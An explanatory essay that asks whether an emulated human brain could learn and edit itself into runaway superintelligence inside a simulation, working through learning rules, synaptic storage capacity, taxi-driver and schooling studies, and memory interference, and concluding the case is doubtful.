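# Could an emulated brain's learning lead to runaway self-improvement inside a simulation?

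## The claim and the steps it depends on

Whole brain emulation, popularly known as mind uploading, is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as a computer program. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a computer powerful enough to handle it. Nobody has done this with a human brain, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists have written about it for decades, partly because people could pause, copy, speed up or alter an emulated mind in ways they can't with a biological one.

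Some writers conclude from this that an emulated brain would keep learning, begin to upgrade itself, and so set off runaway growth in its own ability.

Suppose a laboratory scans the brain of a forty-year-old engineer and runs the resulting model on a host computer, the physical machine that does the calculating. It connects the model to a simulated world with a house, a workshop, a library and perhaps other people. She wakes up and remembers her life. The computer runs fast enough that she lives through fifty years of subjective time (time as she experiences it) in one year of the laboratory's time. In her first decade she learns mathematics and neuroscience. In her second she opens the files that describe her own neurons and makes a small change that helps her think a little better, so she finds the next change sooner. On this view, each improvement continues to speed up the next, and by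 the end of the laboratory's year her mind is far beyond any human's.

The early part of that story requires little more than ordinary human learning over an unusually long life. The later part requires much more, and most of the dispute is about how the early part would lead to it.

### What counts as an emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions closely. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely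 make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define this formally. Let x(t) be the complete state of a brain at moment t and I the input from the senses. A rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g turns the state into behaviour. A computer model with its own state and rule F simulates the brain if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. In practice the match can only be approximate. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a model and its original will diverge, and Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the emulation behave in a way the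 original might have. The emulated engineer is therefore a separate person with her own history from her first day.

No one yet knows how much detail a brain emulation would need. Most of the workshop's participants guessed a level between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each compartment of each cell. All of them assumed that events below some level of detail can be left out without changing how the brain behaves.

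A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which roughly 69 billion are in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another, are harder to count. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The firmest figure is 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent, but it covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked the wiring of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Stanford scientists hope to build a digital twin of the human brain from data they will collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its feasibility. A model fitted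 to data in this way also need not be an emulation, for the same reason that the diary model is not one.

### A stored brain and a running one

A saved brain is a single value of x together with the rule f. Until something applies the rule, the clock does not advance and no thought occurs. A file that survived on a disk for a thousand years would still hold the same engineer with the same last memory. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore do not count a complete scan, a list of the brain's parts, or even a database that joins the two as an emulation. Learning requires execution. The host computer repeatedly works out the next state from the present one, and as it does so it overwrites the numbers that represent the strengths of synapses. The learning is stored in those numbers, and the chip's own wiring stays the same.

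The emulated brain must also be able to learn. Some parts of a brain's state, such as the voltage across a cell's membrane, change within milliseconds. Others change over minutes or years, and the main example is the lasting strength of synapses. A programmer can let the fast parts vary and hold the slow ones fixed, which gives a frozen-weights emulation. An engineer emulated this way could answer a question, but she would form no lasting memory of the conversation and would be no wiser after fifty years. The fruit-fly model that Eon Systems showed in March 2026 has this limitation. It walks and grooms in a simulated body, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that it cannot form a memory.

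Zanichelli and colleagues set a higher minimum standard for an emulation, one that includes full synaptic plasticity, in which activity changes the strength of connections, creates new ones and removes old ones. Sandberg and Bostrom also include a full range of human learning in their criteria for success. An emulation that met either standard would learn by definition. The claim of runaway growth depends on the emulation learning and on someone keeping the machine switched on.

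### Who makes the claim, and on what grounds

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) make what is probably the boldest published version of the claim in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, a paper about whose brain to upload first. They write, "It is inevitable that whole brain emulation will lead to superintelligence." By superintelligence they mean a mind smarter than the brightest humans, to a degree that people cannot now comprehend. They argue in a single paragraph that an emulation would start with perfect memory, process in a fraction of a second what takes a human hours, and most likely have the internet to read. They then ask what would stop such a mind from overtaking the people who made it.

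None of this shows that the outcome is "inevitable". Feygin and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that the emulation is indistinguishable from the original brain, so it would forget things as the original does. The host computer could record everything the engineer saw, but she would have to look it up, as people do now, unless the brain model were altered to build the record into her memory. Her speed would depend on the hardware, and the fact that computers do arithmetic quickly does not mean that one simulating trillions of synapses will think quickly. Internet access helps a mind become well informed, but billions of people already have it. The paper's abstract is more careful. It calls the outcome likely and allows that the emulation might "evolve or be modified" to reach it, which could mean that human engineers make the changes.

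The idea of runaway self-improvement is older than the claim about emulated brains, and its best-known form does not mention them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the idea to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

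Good's argument starts with a machine already far more intelligent than any human, while the emulated engineer starts with the intelligence of one engineer. His argument doesn't explain how she would get from there to the machine's level. Chalmers finds the general case for an explosion plausible and states it formally, but he doubts that emulation alone can close this gap. He observes that, past a certain accuracy, better emulation produces better copies of the same brains rather than more intelligent ones, so emulation "will not on its own suffice". To go further, emulated researchers on fast hardware might speed up the development of some other kind of AI, or somebody might modify the emulated brains themselves. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, has a similar gap. Its list of routes to greater-than-human intelligence includes "mind uploading (via brain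 scan) and subsequent improvement", but that route depends almost entirely on the improvement, which the list doesn't explain.

### The steps

Filling in the "subsequent improvement" takes seven steps, if the engineer is to do it herself and from inside her simulated world.

1. The emulation must learn. Experience has to change its synapses roughly as it changes those of a living brain, by rules that the modellers have got right.
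2. Learning must raise general ability. Portuguese and plumbing will not do. She has to get better at problems she has never met, and in particular at the problem of improving minds.
3. The mind must be able to edit itself. Self-editing means deliberate change to one's own neurons, learning rules or code, as opposed to the change that comes with practice. She needs permission to write to her own files, tools for doing so, and a way back if it goes wrong. A mailing-list post of March 1999, *Upgrading*, already has an answer to the last of these: make backups and operate on a duplicate. Motive seems the smallest difficulty. A commenter in the online discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* takes it for granted that an emulation with some control of its own make-up "would consider improving itself".
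4. Good edits must be findable. There are astronomically many ways to alter a brain and presumably few that help. Sandberg and Bostrom count it as an advantage of emulation that one can copy a brain without understanding why it is built as it is. For the engineer this is a drawback, since her brain comes without a manual. She also has to judge whether an edit has worked, using the faculties that she has just edited. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) points to this feature of strong self-modification, in which the system's own evaluators fall within the scope of change.
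5. The hardware must suffice. It has to run her at all, run her fast enough to matter, and have room to spare if improvement means a larger brain or many copies.
6. The simulated world must supply what growth needs, such as hard problems, honest feedback, and facts that are not already in the library. Feygin and colleagues get round this by giving the emulation the internet, and at that point it is no longer growing on what its own world contains.
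7. The gains must compound. Each improvement has to make further improvement easier, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of whatever remains to be found.

The claim requires all seven steps to hold, which is less likely than it may seem. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all seven hold is about 48 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 21 per cent. This calculation is crude, because most of the steps can hold to some degree and are not simply true or false. Alternatively, a team outside the computer could find and make the edits, or a thousand copies of a good engineer might get further than one improved engineer. Those routes may well lead to rapid growth, but people and machines outside the simulated world would be responsible for much of it, so that is a different claim.

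### More skilled, faster, or runaway

Three different outcomes are often confused. In the first, the emulation learns but never finds a useful edit to itself, so it only becomes a more skilled mind. After fifty subjective years, the engineer might be a fine mathematician and know several other trades, as a healthy, studious person might after an extra fifty years of life. Other people would still be able to understand her.

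A faster mind has the same thoughts in less outside time. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed with no other relevant change is not a gain in intelligence. This is reasonable in a simulated world, because if the host computer runs the engineer and her surroundings ten times faster, her kettle still takes as long to boil by her own clock. Hutter asks whether anyone inside could notice an intelligence explosion if everything sped up uniformly. The speed still matters a great deal to people outside, who get ten years of her work in one year.

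Self-improvement is runaway only if each improvement raises the ability to make the next, and the rate of relative gain rises over time until some limit stops it. Suppose, generously, that ability can be measured in units, and that the engineer gains 8 per cent in the first year after she starts to edit herself. If the yearly gain then halves every year, she never gets more than about 17 per cent above where she started. If it stays at 8 per cent, she is 47 times as able after fifty years, which is enormous but not runaway, because the rate never rises. If it rises by one percentage point a year, to 9 per cent, then 10, and so on, she is close to a million times as able after fifty years. The first year's gain is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which one she is in.

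## How synapses change in a running emulation

Any improvement the engineer makes in a year has to start with changes in her synapses. The host computer makes those changes by applying a learning rule, which specifies how a synapse changes given the activity and chemistry around it. Without a learning rule, she is a frozen-weights emulation, whose synapses stay at the same strength. If the rule is slightly wrong, she will still learn, but perhaps not what the original engineer would have learned, and the error may take years to show.

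### Seconds, hours and weeks

The quickest changes last from milliseconds to seconds. When a neuron fires, it releases small packets of chemical transmitter at its synapses. A rapid burst can use up the packets faster than the cell replaces them, so each spike has less effect than the one before, which is called short-term depression. At other synapses, calcium builds up during the burst and each spike releases more transmitter than the last, which is called short-term facilitation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a standard model by Tsodyks and Markram, in which a synapse has a pool of resources that runs down with use and refills with time. If each spike uses half of what is left, the third spike in a quick burst has a quarter of the effect of the first. The pool soon refills, and the burst leaves no lasting change in the synapse.

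Lasting memories need slower changes. Long-term potentiation strengthens a synapse, and long-term depression weakens it, for hours, days or longer, partly because the receiving cell adds or removes receptors in its membrane at the synapse. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and prune old ones. Growth takes more programming than potentiation, which only changes a number already in the model. A new synapse adds an entry to the list of connections, so the program also needs a rule for which neurons may connect and when.

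### A rule for single spikes

Most models of long-term change descend from a proposal that the psychologist Donald Hebb made in 1949: when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them strengthens. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity applies this idea to individual spikes. Let Δt be the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's spike. The change in strength, Δw, is

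Δw = A · exp(−Δt/τ) when the sender fires first (Δt > 0)

Δw = −A · exp(−|Δt|/τ) when the sender fires second (Δt < 0)

Here A is the size of the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the time between the spikes grows. Fits to real synapses often need different values of A and τ for each case.

If A = 0.01, τ = 20 ms and Δt = 10 ms, then exp(−0.5) is about 0.61 and each pairing adds about 0.006 to the synapse's strength. At one pairing a second, a minute adds about 0.36, so a synapse that began with a strength of 1 ends at 1.36. If the spikes come in the opposite order, it weakens to 0.64 instead. With a gap of 40 ms, each pairing adds only 0.0014. Over time the rule strengthens inputs that could have helped to cause a spike and weakens those that came too late.

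The formula simplifies even what happens in a laboratory dish. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simple versions do not capture how synaptic change depends on firing frequency and bursts. More elaborate models account for several spikes at a time, or simulate the calcium that flows into the cell and drives the change.

### Strength that grows without limit

Hebbian rules contain a feedback loop. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire just after the sender, which strengthens the synapse further. In the simplest case, the sender has activity x, the synapse has strength w, and the receiver's activity is y = wx. A basic Hebbian rule adds ηxy to the strength at each step, where η is a small learning rate. Since y = wx, the addition is ηx²w, which is proportional to the synapse's current strength, and the rule has no term that limits the growth. If ηx² is 0.01, the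 strength doubles about every 70 steps and is roughly 21,000 times its starting value after 1,000 steps.

This exponential growth is a fault, though it may look like the runaway improvement the engineer hopes for. Synapses store information by differing in strength. Suppose a neuron responds to the smell of gas but not coffee because its inputs from gas-sensitive cells are strong and its other inputs are weak. If every input rises to the maximum, the neuron fires for both smells, and its firing no longer distinguishes them. If this happened across the whole brain, the result would be closer to a seizure than to greater intelligence.

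Too much excitation can destroy information, as it did in a model of the fruit fly brain, although learning was not the cause there. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) found that 44 excitatory neurons in the smell pathway made the model's responses to all odours nearly identical. The sets of cells active for any two odours overlapped by 0.96 on average, where 1 means identical. When Asis made those neurons inhibitory instead, the overlap fell to 0.06.

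Brains keep synaptic strength in check in several ways. In synaptic scaling, for example, a neuron that has fired too much for hours or days weakens all its inputs by the same factor, which preserves their relative strengths. Modellers use upper and lower limits, a slow drift back towards the original strength, or a correction built into the learning rule. Oja's rule, for example, changes the strength by ηy(x − yw). With a single input, the change is ηx²w(1 − w²), so the synapse grows while its strength is below 1, shrinks while it is above 1, and settles at 1. With many inputs, one synapse can then gain only if others lose. Plasticity that works properly therefore redistributes a limited total strength, and any gain in ability has to come from a better arrangement.

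### What existing models include

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on separate four-step scales for plasticity and for learning horizon, the length of time over which a model learns.

| Step | Plasticity | Learning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Network and synapses never change | No learning |
| Second | Limited, such as short-term plasticity | Seconds |
| Third | More extensive, such as spike-timing rules | Days |
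| Highest | Full, with growth and pruning of connections | Years |

Only the highest step for plasticity meets Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation. The human-scale models they use to estimate hardware needs fall well short of it. In the simpler model, synapses always respond in the same way. The more detailed one adds the short-term pool of resources described above. Neither has long-term plasticity, and they acknowledge that such emulations could not form new memories. Their estimates therefore leave out whatever computing power long-term plasticity would need.

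The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 of those neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its builders adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulated worm moves in realistic zigzags and can follow a chemical trail, but its synapses keep the strengths the builders gave them. A living worm, by contrast, learns to approach a smell it has met with food.

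Fly models have far more neurons and, until recently, had the same limitation. Shiu and colleagues built the best-known one in 2024 from the wiring of an adult female fly's brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set each connection's strength to its number of synapses times a single constant. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91 per cent of the model's 164 testable predictions about feeding and grooming circuits were right, which is impressive for such a crude method. But the synapses never change in this model or in the walking fly from Eon Systems.

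After the release of a male fly's wiring in 2026, people posted many videos on social media of virtual flies that seemed to play computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them and concluded that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that it was overtrained on one track and did not generalise to others. Some projects trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, which made the wiring irrelevant.

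Asis's model, published in November 2026, adds learning to the model of Shiu and colleagues by making one kind of connection plastic. These are the 18,674 links from Kenyon cells, which encode odours, to output neurons that steer the fly towards or away from a smell. When an odour comes with punishment, each affected link weakens by η × e × d × w₀, where e is the firing rate of the Kenyon cell, d is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons that signal punishment, w₀ is the link's original strength, and η is 0.000005. If the Kenyon cell fires 20 times a second and the dopamine neurons fire 100 times a second, the link loses 1 per cent of its original strength in one trial.

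Asis paired an odour with punishment 30 times. The response of the neurons that promote approach fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second. Their response to an odour presented without punishment changed little, and the simulated brain learned almost nothing with the rule switched off. The same trained brain then learned about a second odour 85.5 per cent as strongly as an untrained brain did, and kept 88 per cent of what it had learned about the first.

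This is real learning inside a whole-brain model, but on a very small scale. Asis wrote the rule by hand, following measurements in living flies, and supplied the punishment by driving 12 dopamine neurons directly, because the model has no sensors for pain. The rule reproduced the experiment that inspired it but had trouble reversing what the fly had learned. In a version with a simulated body, punishment near an odour slowed the fly's walk from 2.14 millimetres a second to about 0.2. When Asis tried to undo the lesson, the speed recovered to 0.95 the first time and never passed 0.32 in three later cycles. The rule could only weaken synapses, apart from a slow drift back, so it could not fully undo the lesson. A different rule, which also strengthened a synapse when dopamine came before the odour, restored about 97 per cent of the original speed in all four cycles.

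A network with a fly's wiring can also learn by methods that no fly uses. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, trained a network with a male fly's wiring to add whole numbers totalling up to 100. It got 92.8 per cent of new sums right, against 67.9 per cent for networks with scrambled wiring. An optimiser, a program outside the network, compared the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusted a number on each of 25.6 million connections. Cho and colleagues kept only the map of which neurons connect to which, and gave the connections new starting strengths. Doing the same to the engineer's brain might make it good at sums, but it would erase her memories.

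Success with flies may also be a poor guide to success with people. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what flies do, whereas learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. A fly model can still groom its antennae without plasticity, but a human model without it would lack a capacity that people use all day.

### Why learning rules are harder to obtain than wiring

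A wiring diagram records a brain's synapses at a single moment. To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the tissue, so they see each synapse only once. A learning rule describes how a synapse changes over time. Measuring that rule requires observing the same synapse at least twice and knowing what the two neurons it connects did in between.

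Zanichelli and colleagues cite work on the mouse cortex by Holler and colleagues, who found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. A scan of the engineer's brain might therefore give a fair estimate of how strong each synapse was that day, but it would reveal much less about how the synapse was going to change.

Scientists can observe living tissue repeatedly, but not yet at the scale and resolution needed to work out how synapses change. Long-term plasticity unfolds over hours or days through chains of molecular events that Zanichelli and colleagues describe as difficult to monitor in a living brain. Larval zebrafish have transparent brains and are among the easiest animals to image, yet Zanichelli and colleagues' survey found no substantive plasticity datasets for them. In every species the survey covers, the longest recordings of brain activity are at least 100 to 1,000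 times shorter than the animal's lifespan.

Learning also depends on conditions that a wiring diagram omits. Cells must switch on genes and build new proteins to form a lasting memory, and sleep, stress and hormones all affect how much a person retains. Someone who takes a benzodiazepine, a common type of sedative, may hold a conversation and not remember it the next day. The spike-timing formula doesn't include any of these effects, and there is little data for adding them. Zanichelli and colleagues count validated fluorescent sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the brain's neuromodulators and neuropeptides, the chemicals that adjust how neurons and synapses behave, although the genome of the worm *C. elegans* alone encodes more than 300 neuropeptides.

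Learning rules probably differ less between people than wiring does, because they depend largely on types of cell and molecule that everyone shares. If so, scientists would need to work out most of the rules only once, and could then reuse them with small adjustments in every human emulation.

### Fast thought and lasting learning

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of a plan to upload human brains before 2040, makes a serious case that an emulation can ignore most of the molecular detail. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse across the tiny gap at a synapse but not much further, so everything else that contributes to a quick thought must be electrical. In brain tissue, voltage differences exist only across membranes. Thinking therefore depends on membranes and synapses, and a modeller can leave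 out the machinery that regulates genes.

Davidad, the researcher behind the plan, cautions that membranes contain many kinds of protein, that at least dozens of these probably process signals differently, and that a scan would have to measure how densely each kind is packed. Davidad also thinks that much of human memory is stored in the relative density of receptors at synapses. Another participant replies that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, affect synaptic plasticity, so the argument from speed does not necessarily rule them out.

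The argument from speed holds for fast decisions, because a process that takes an hour cannot contribute to a decision that takes half a second. But such a process can set the synaptic strengths on which the next day's decisions depend, so the argument does not justify leaving it out of an emulated mind that has to learn for fifty years.

In 1953 a surgeon removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides to treat severe epilepsy. Molaison could still talk and reason afterwards, but he formed almost no new memories of events in the remaining 55 years of his life. An emulation with only the fast processes might be similarly impaired, or more so, since Molaison could still learn new motor skills.

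### Small errors over a long life

A slightly wrong learning rule might do no visible harm in a day. But if some of the engineer's synapses gained 0.1 per cent too much strength every day and nothing corrected the error, they would be 44 per cent too strong after a year and at 38 times their correct strength after ten years. A good stabilising rule would correct an error this simple. It might not correct one that left total strength normal but changed which memories survived. For example, if a memory should fade by 1 per cent a year, 61 per cent of it should remain after fifty years. If it fades by 3 per cent a year instead, only 22 per cent will remain.

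Asis's fly illustrates how sensitive a learning model can be to a single setting. To get enough Kenyon cells to respond, Asis had to multiply the signals that reach them by 8, a figure chosen by hand. With the same learning rule but a multiplier of 6, the model learned about half as much about the first odour and about a quarter as much about the second.

The closest comparison may be a drug that mildly alters a person's mood or memory over many years. The engineer would probably remain coherent and recognisable, but she might become more anxious, more rigid or slower to learn than she would otherwise have been. She might also drift into states that no living brain can reach. All of this is conjecture, because nobody has run a model of a human mind for even a day.

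Existing tests would not catch such slow errors. ZAPBench, which Zanichelli and colleagues rank among the field's most advanced benchmarks, tests how well a model predicts 30 seconds of activity in a larval zebrafish brain. Tests of behaviour can run for longer, but a model can pass them for the wrong reasons. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three co-authors connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked much like a real fly, although it was biologically meaningless.

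A fast host computer would let researchers run the engineer through fifty subjective years in one year, see what went wrong, restore her from a backup and try another rule. They would notice if she went mad, but they might not notice if she became a little duller, because they would have no ninety-year-old original with the same experiences to compare her with.

Someone who wants runaway growth, and does not mind if the engineer becomes a different person, could accept a learning rule that differs from the brain's own, as long as it keeps her sane and able to learn. This makes the first step considerably easier. But one of the main attractions of copying a brain is that evolution has already found learning rules that stay stable for a lifetime, and modellers who used a different rule would have to find a stable one themselves.

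## How much ability learning alone could add

If the modellers get the learning rules right, the engineer will learn exactly as she would in a healthy body. Even if nobody edits her brain model, she may gain a great deal of ability, because she has far more time than any student before her.

### The best case

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson tries to work out how a society of emulated people would live. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex essay on the book, lists the attractions: emulated people need no food, never fall ill and never die of old age. The engineer could study for ten hours a day, 300 days a year, for 200 subjective years, or 600,000 hours in total. A long human career provides perhaps 80,000.

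Illness and death often end a career when the person knows most, but the engineer could keep working. She could also learn several subjects in depth. A neuroscientist who wonders whether a neural circuit would run well on a certain chip has to ask a chip designer, who may not understand the question. Someone who had spent forty years in each field could work it out herself. If improving minds depends mainly on having all the relevant knowledge in one head, she might make a lot of progress through learning alone.

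Backups make long study less risky. If an emulated student spends ten years on a bad theory and can't stop thinking in its terms, the laboratory can restore her from a backup made before she began. It can also send several copies through different courses of study and keep whichever does best, although the copies can share what they learn only by telling one another. Some of Hanson's other techniques suit workers better than students. *Book Review* describes an employer who copies an emulated surgeon after a good night's sleep and replaces her with that same rested copy whenever she tires. A student replaced this way would lose everything she had learned since the copy was made.

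### What her synapses can hold

A brain with a fixed number of synapses has finite storage. The best-known estimate of how much each synapse holds comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They looked in the rat hippocampus for pairs of synapses that one neuron's outgoing fibre makes on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so they should be the same size if the brain sets synaptic strength precisely. In the small set of pairs they measured, the sizes nearly matched. The typical variation within a pair was 8.3 per cent of the average, while the largest synapses in the tissue were about 60 times the size of the smallest.

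The number of distinguishable sizes follows from those two figures. With that much variation, two sizes must differ by about 17 per cent before an ideal observer can tell them apart 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. The number of such steps in a 60-fold range is

N = log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

Storing one of 26 values takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. For 170 trillion synapses, slightly more than the neocortex has, the total is about 800 trillion bits, or 100 terabytes.

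Later estimates are mostly lower, but not by much. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same patch of hippocampus with fewer assumptions about noise. They found 24 distinguishable synapse sizes and 4.1 to 4.59 bits per synapse, which gives 87 to 98 terabytes. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) estimates 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or 40 to 72 terabytes. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, assumes about 1,000 terabytes for the brain, but mistakes Bartol's 4.7 bits for 4.7 distinguishable states, so that figure is a poor check on the others.

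All of these figures describe what someone with perfect access to the synapses could read from them. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* (2014) points out that a network of neurons may be able to store and retrieve much less. Synapses are unreliable, and Bartol and colleagues acknowledge that a single spike cannot reveal a synapse's strength this precisely. But the figures also leave out the information held in the wiring. If a new synapse could form in any of 1,000 places, its location could carry up to 10 bits, more than its strength does.

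The engineer would take about 270,000 years to fill 100 terabytes with text if she memorised one book a day, since that space would hold 100 million books at one megabyte each. But brains spread each memory over many synapses that also take part in other memories, so her memories would start to interfere with each other long before she reached the last book.

We also cannot infer much about the limits of skill from finite storage. A table of the products of every pair of six-digit numbers has 810 billion entries, but the method for calculating them fits on a page. As the engineer learns better methods, she may need to remember less. She can also keep notes, write programs and look things up. These external records could grow for as long as someone paid for more disks. But they would not increase the number of ideas she could hold in mind at once, and some problems are hard because many parts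 have to fit together at the same time.

### What years of study do for people

The training of London taxi drivers is about the closest thing to an experiment on intensive adult learning. To qualify, trainees must memorise some 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest within six miles of Charing Cross. Woollett and Maguire (*Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, 2011) tested and scanned 79 male trainees at the start of this training and 31 men who were not training. Most of the men returned three to four years later, when 39 of the returning trainees had qualified and 20 had not.

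The groups had been alike at the start. By the end, grey matter had increased at the back of the hippocampus in the men who qualified, and nowhere else in their brains. Neither the failed trainees nor the other men showed any change. The men who qualified had studied for an average of 35 hours a week, twice as long as those who failed, for a total of nearly 6,000 hours. The engineer's 600,000 hours would be enough for about a hundred such courses.

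But the qualified drivers had become worse at something else. When they tried to redraw a complicated figure from memory after half an hour, they did worse than the men who had never trained. Comparisons of drivers already on the road had found similar weaknesses. In *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (2009), licensed drivers remembered fewer newly learned pairs of words than other people did. *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* (2010) mentions that they also took longer to learn where sixteen objects belonged on a table. These weaknesses are modest, and nobody knows whether a second or tenth course of the same size would add to them. But they do suggest that the gains from the hundred courses would not simply add up.

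Knowing London is also a narrow kind of ability. Schooling seems to have a broader effect. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. It included only studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of cleverer children to stay in school longer.

| How the studies isolated schooling | Gain per extra year |
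|---|---|
| Compared adults after adjusting for an earlier test score | 1.2 IQ points |
| Used laws that made pupils stay in school longer | 2.1 IQ points |
| Compared children born just before and after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

The average over all the studies was 3.4 points a year. That rate can't plausibly hold over fifty years of study, because it would add 170 points and put the engineer far beyond the range of any IQ test. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains from successive years add up, but thought they probably shrink and eventually level off. The largest estimate comes from children of about ten, and no study they found had checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

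The engineer is forty and already has a degree, so the smallest estimate is probably the most relevant to her, but it is also the least certain. Tests taken in adolescence measure ability imperfectly, and if two people get the same score, the one with slightly higher ability is more likely to go to university. Some of the ability that university appears to add may therefore have been there already. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) raises this problem and questions whether higher education has even a small effect on intelligence.

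Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also could not tell whether the extra points reflected a rise in general intelligence or only in a collection of particular skills. In the comparisons of children born on either side of the cut-off date, a year of school added 6.2 points on tests of things that schools teach, such as arithmetic, and 3.8 on other tests, so the gain extended beyond what schools teach.

Attempts to train general ability directly have done worse. Psychologists use "near transfer" to mean that practice at one task helps with a similar one, and "far transfer" to mean that it helps with something only loosely related. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) reviewed a combined analysis of 14 meta-analyses, with nearly 22,000 participants, on memory exercises, video games, music, chess and exercise games. The analysis found near transfer, but far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations,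 or about two IQ points, before any correction. Far transfer fell to zero when the analysis corrected for unpublished failures and included only studies whose control groups were also given an activity.

Not everyone in the field accepts this. *Training Willpower* (2022) looked at 16 meta-analyses of training in attention, memory and self-control, and found that ten reported near transfer and four reported far transfer. Gobet and Sala answer that a few positive results will turn up by chance even if the true effect is zero, and that the results they combined varied no more than chance would predict. Their argument is convincing for the programmes people have tested, but those were fairly short, so they can't rule out that decades of serious study have an effect that a course of memory games doesn't.

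The engineer may not need far transfer. If she wants to get better at improving minds, she can study neuroscience instead of chess, and near transfer would then help her with problems that resemble those she has practised. It would help less with problems nobody has solved, because they may resemble nothing in her training. A long programme of self-improvement would consist largely of these unsolved problems.

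Practice would also help her less and less. Psychologists often describe the time a person takes over a task with a power law, T = T₁n⁻ᵇ, where T₁ is the time for the first attempt, n is the number of attempts and b is how fast the person improves. If b is 0.3 and the first attempt takes an hour, the tenth takes 30 minutes, the hundredth 15, and the thousandth seven and a half. The first halving takes nine more attempts, and the third takes 900. People get past a plateau by switching to a new method, which can start a new curve. But someone has to find that method, and repeating the old one doesn't necessarily help them find it.

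### Old memories and new ones

Because memories share synapses, learning one thing can damage the memory of another. This is called interference, and it can happen with only two synapses. Suppose a neuron's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the x's are inputs and the w's are synaptic strengths. The neuron first learns memory A, that the inputs (1, 1) should give 1, and both strengths end up at 0.5. Then it learns memory B, that the inputs (1, 0) should give 0. Only the first input is active in B, so a rule that corrects errors lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. The neuron now gives the right output for B, but it gives 0.5 for A instead of 1.

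The neuron could have stored both memories exactly, with strengths of 0 and 1, and training it on A and B in turn would have produced those strengths. This kind of interference comes from the order of learning, not a shortage of space, so revision can cure it. But revision takes time. Suppose each year's worth of learning needs ten hours of revision a year to stay fresh. After 200 years, the engineer would be spending 2,000 hours a year on revision, which is roughly a full-time job. In practice she would space her revision more cleverly and let some subjects go.

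Artificial neural networks suffer badly from interference, which damages past learning, and they can also lose the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks on long sequences of tasks, including image recognition. The networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they learned no better than a shallow network, one with hardly any layers between input and output. This result could reasonably have worried someone who expected an emulated brain to learn for centuries.

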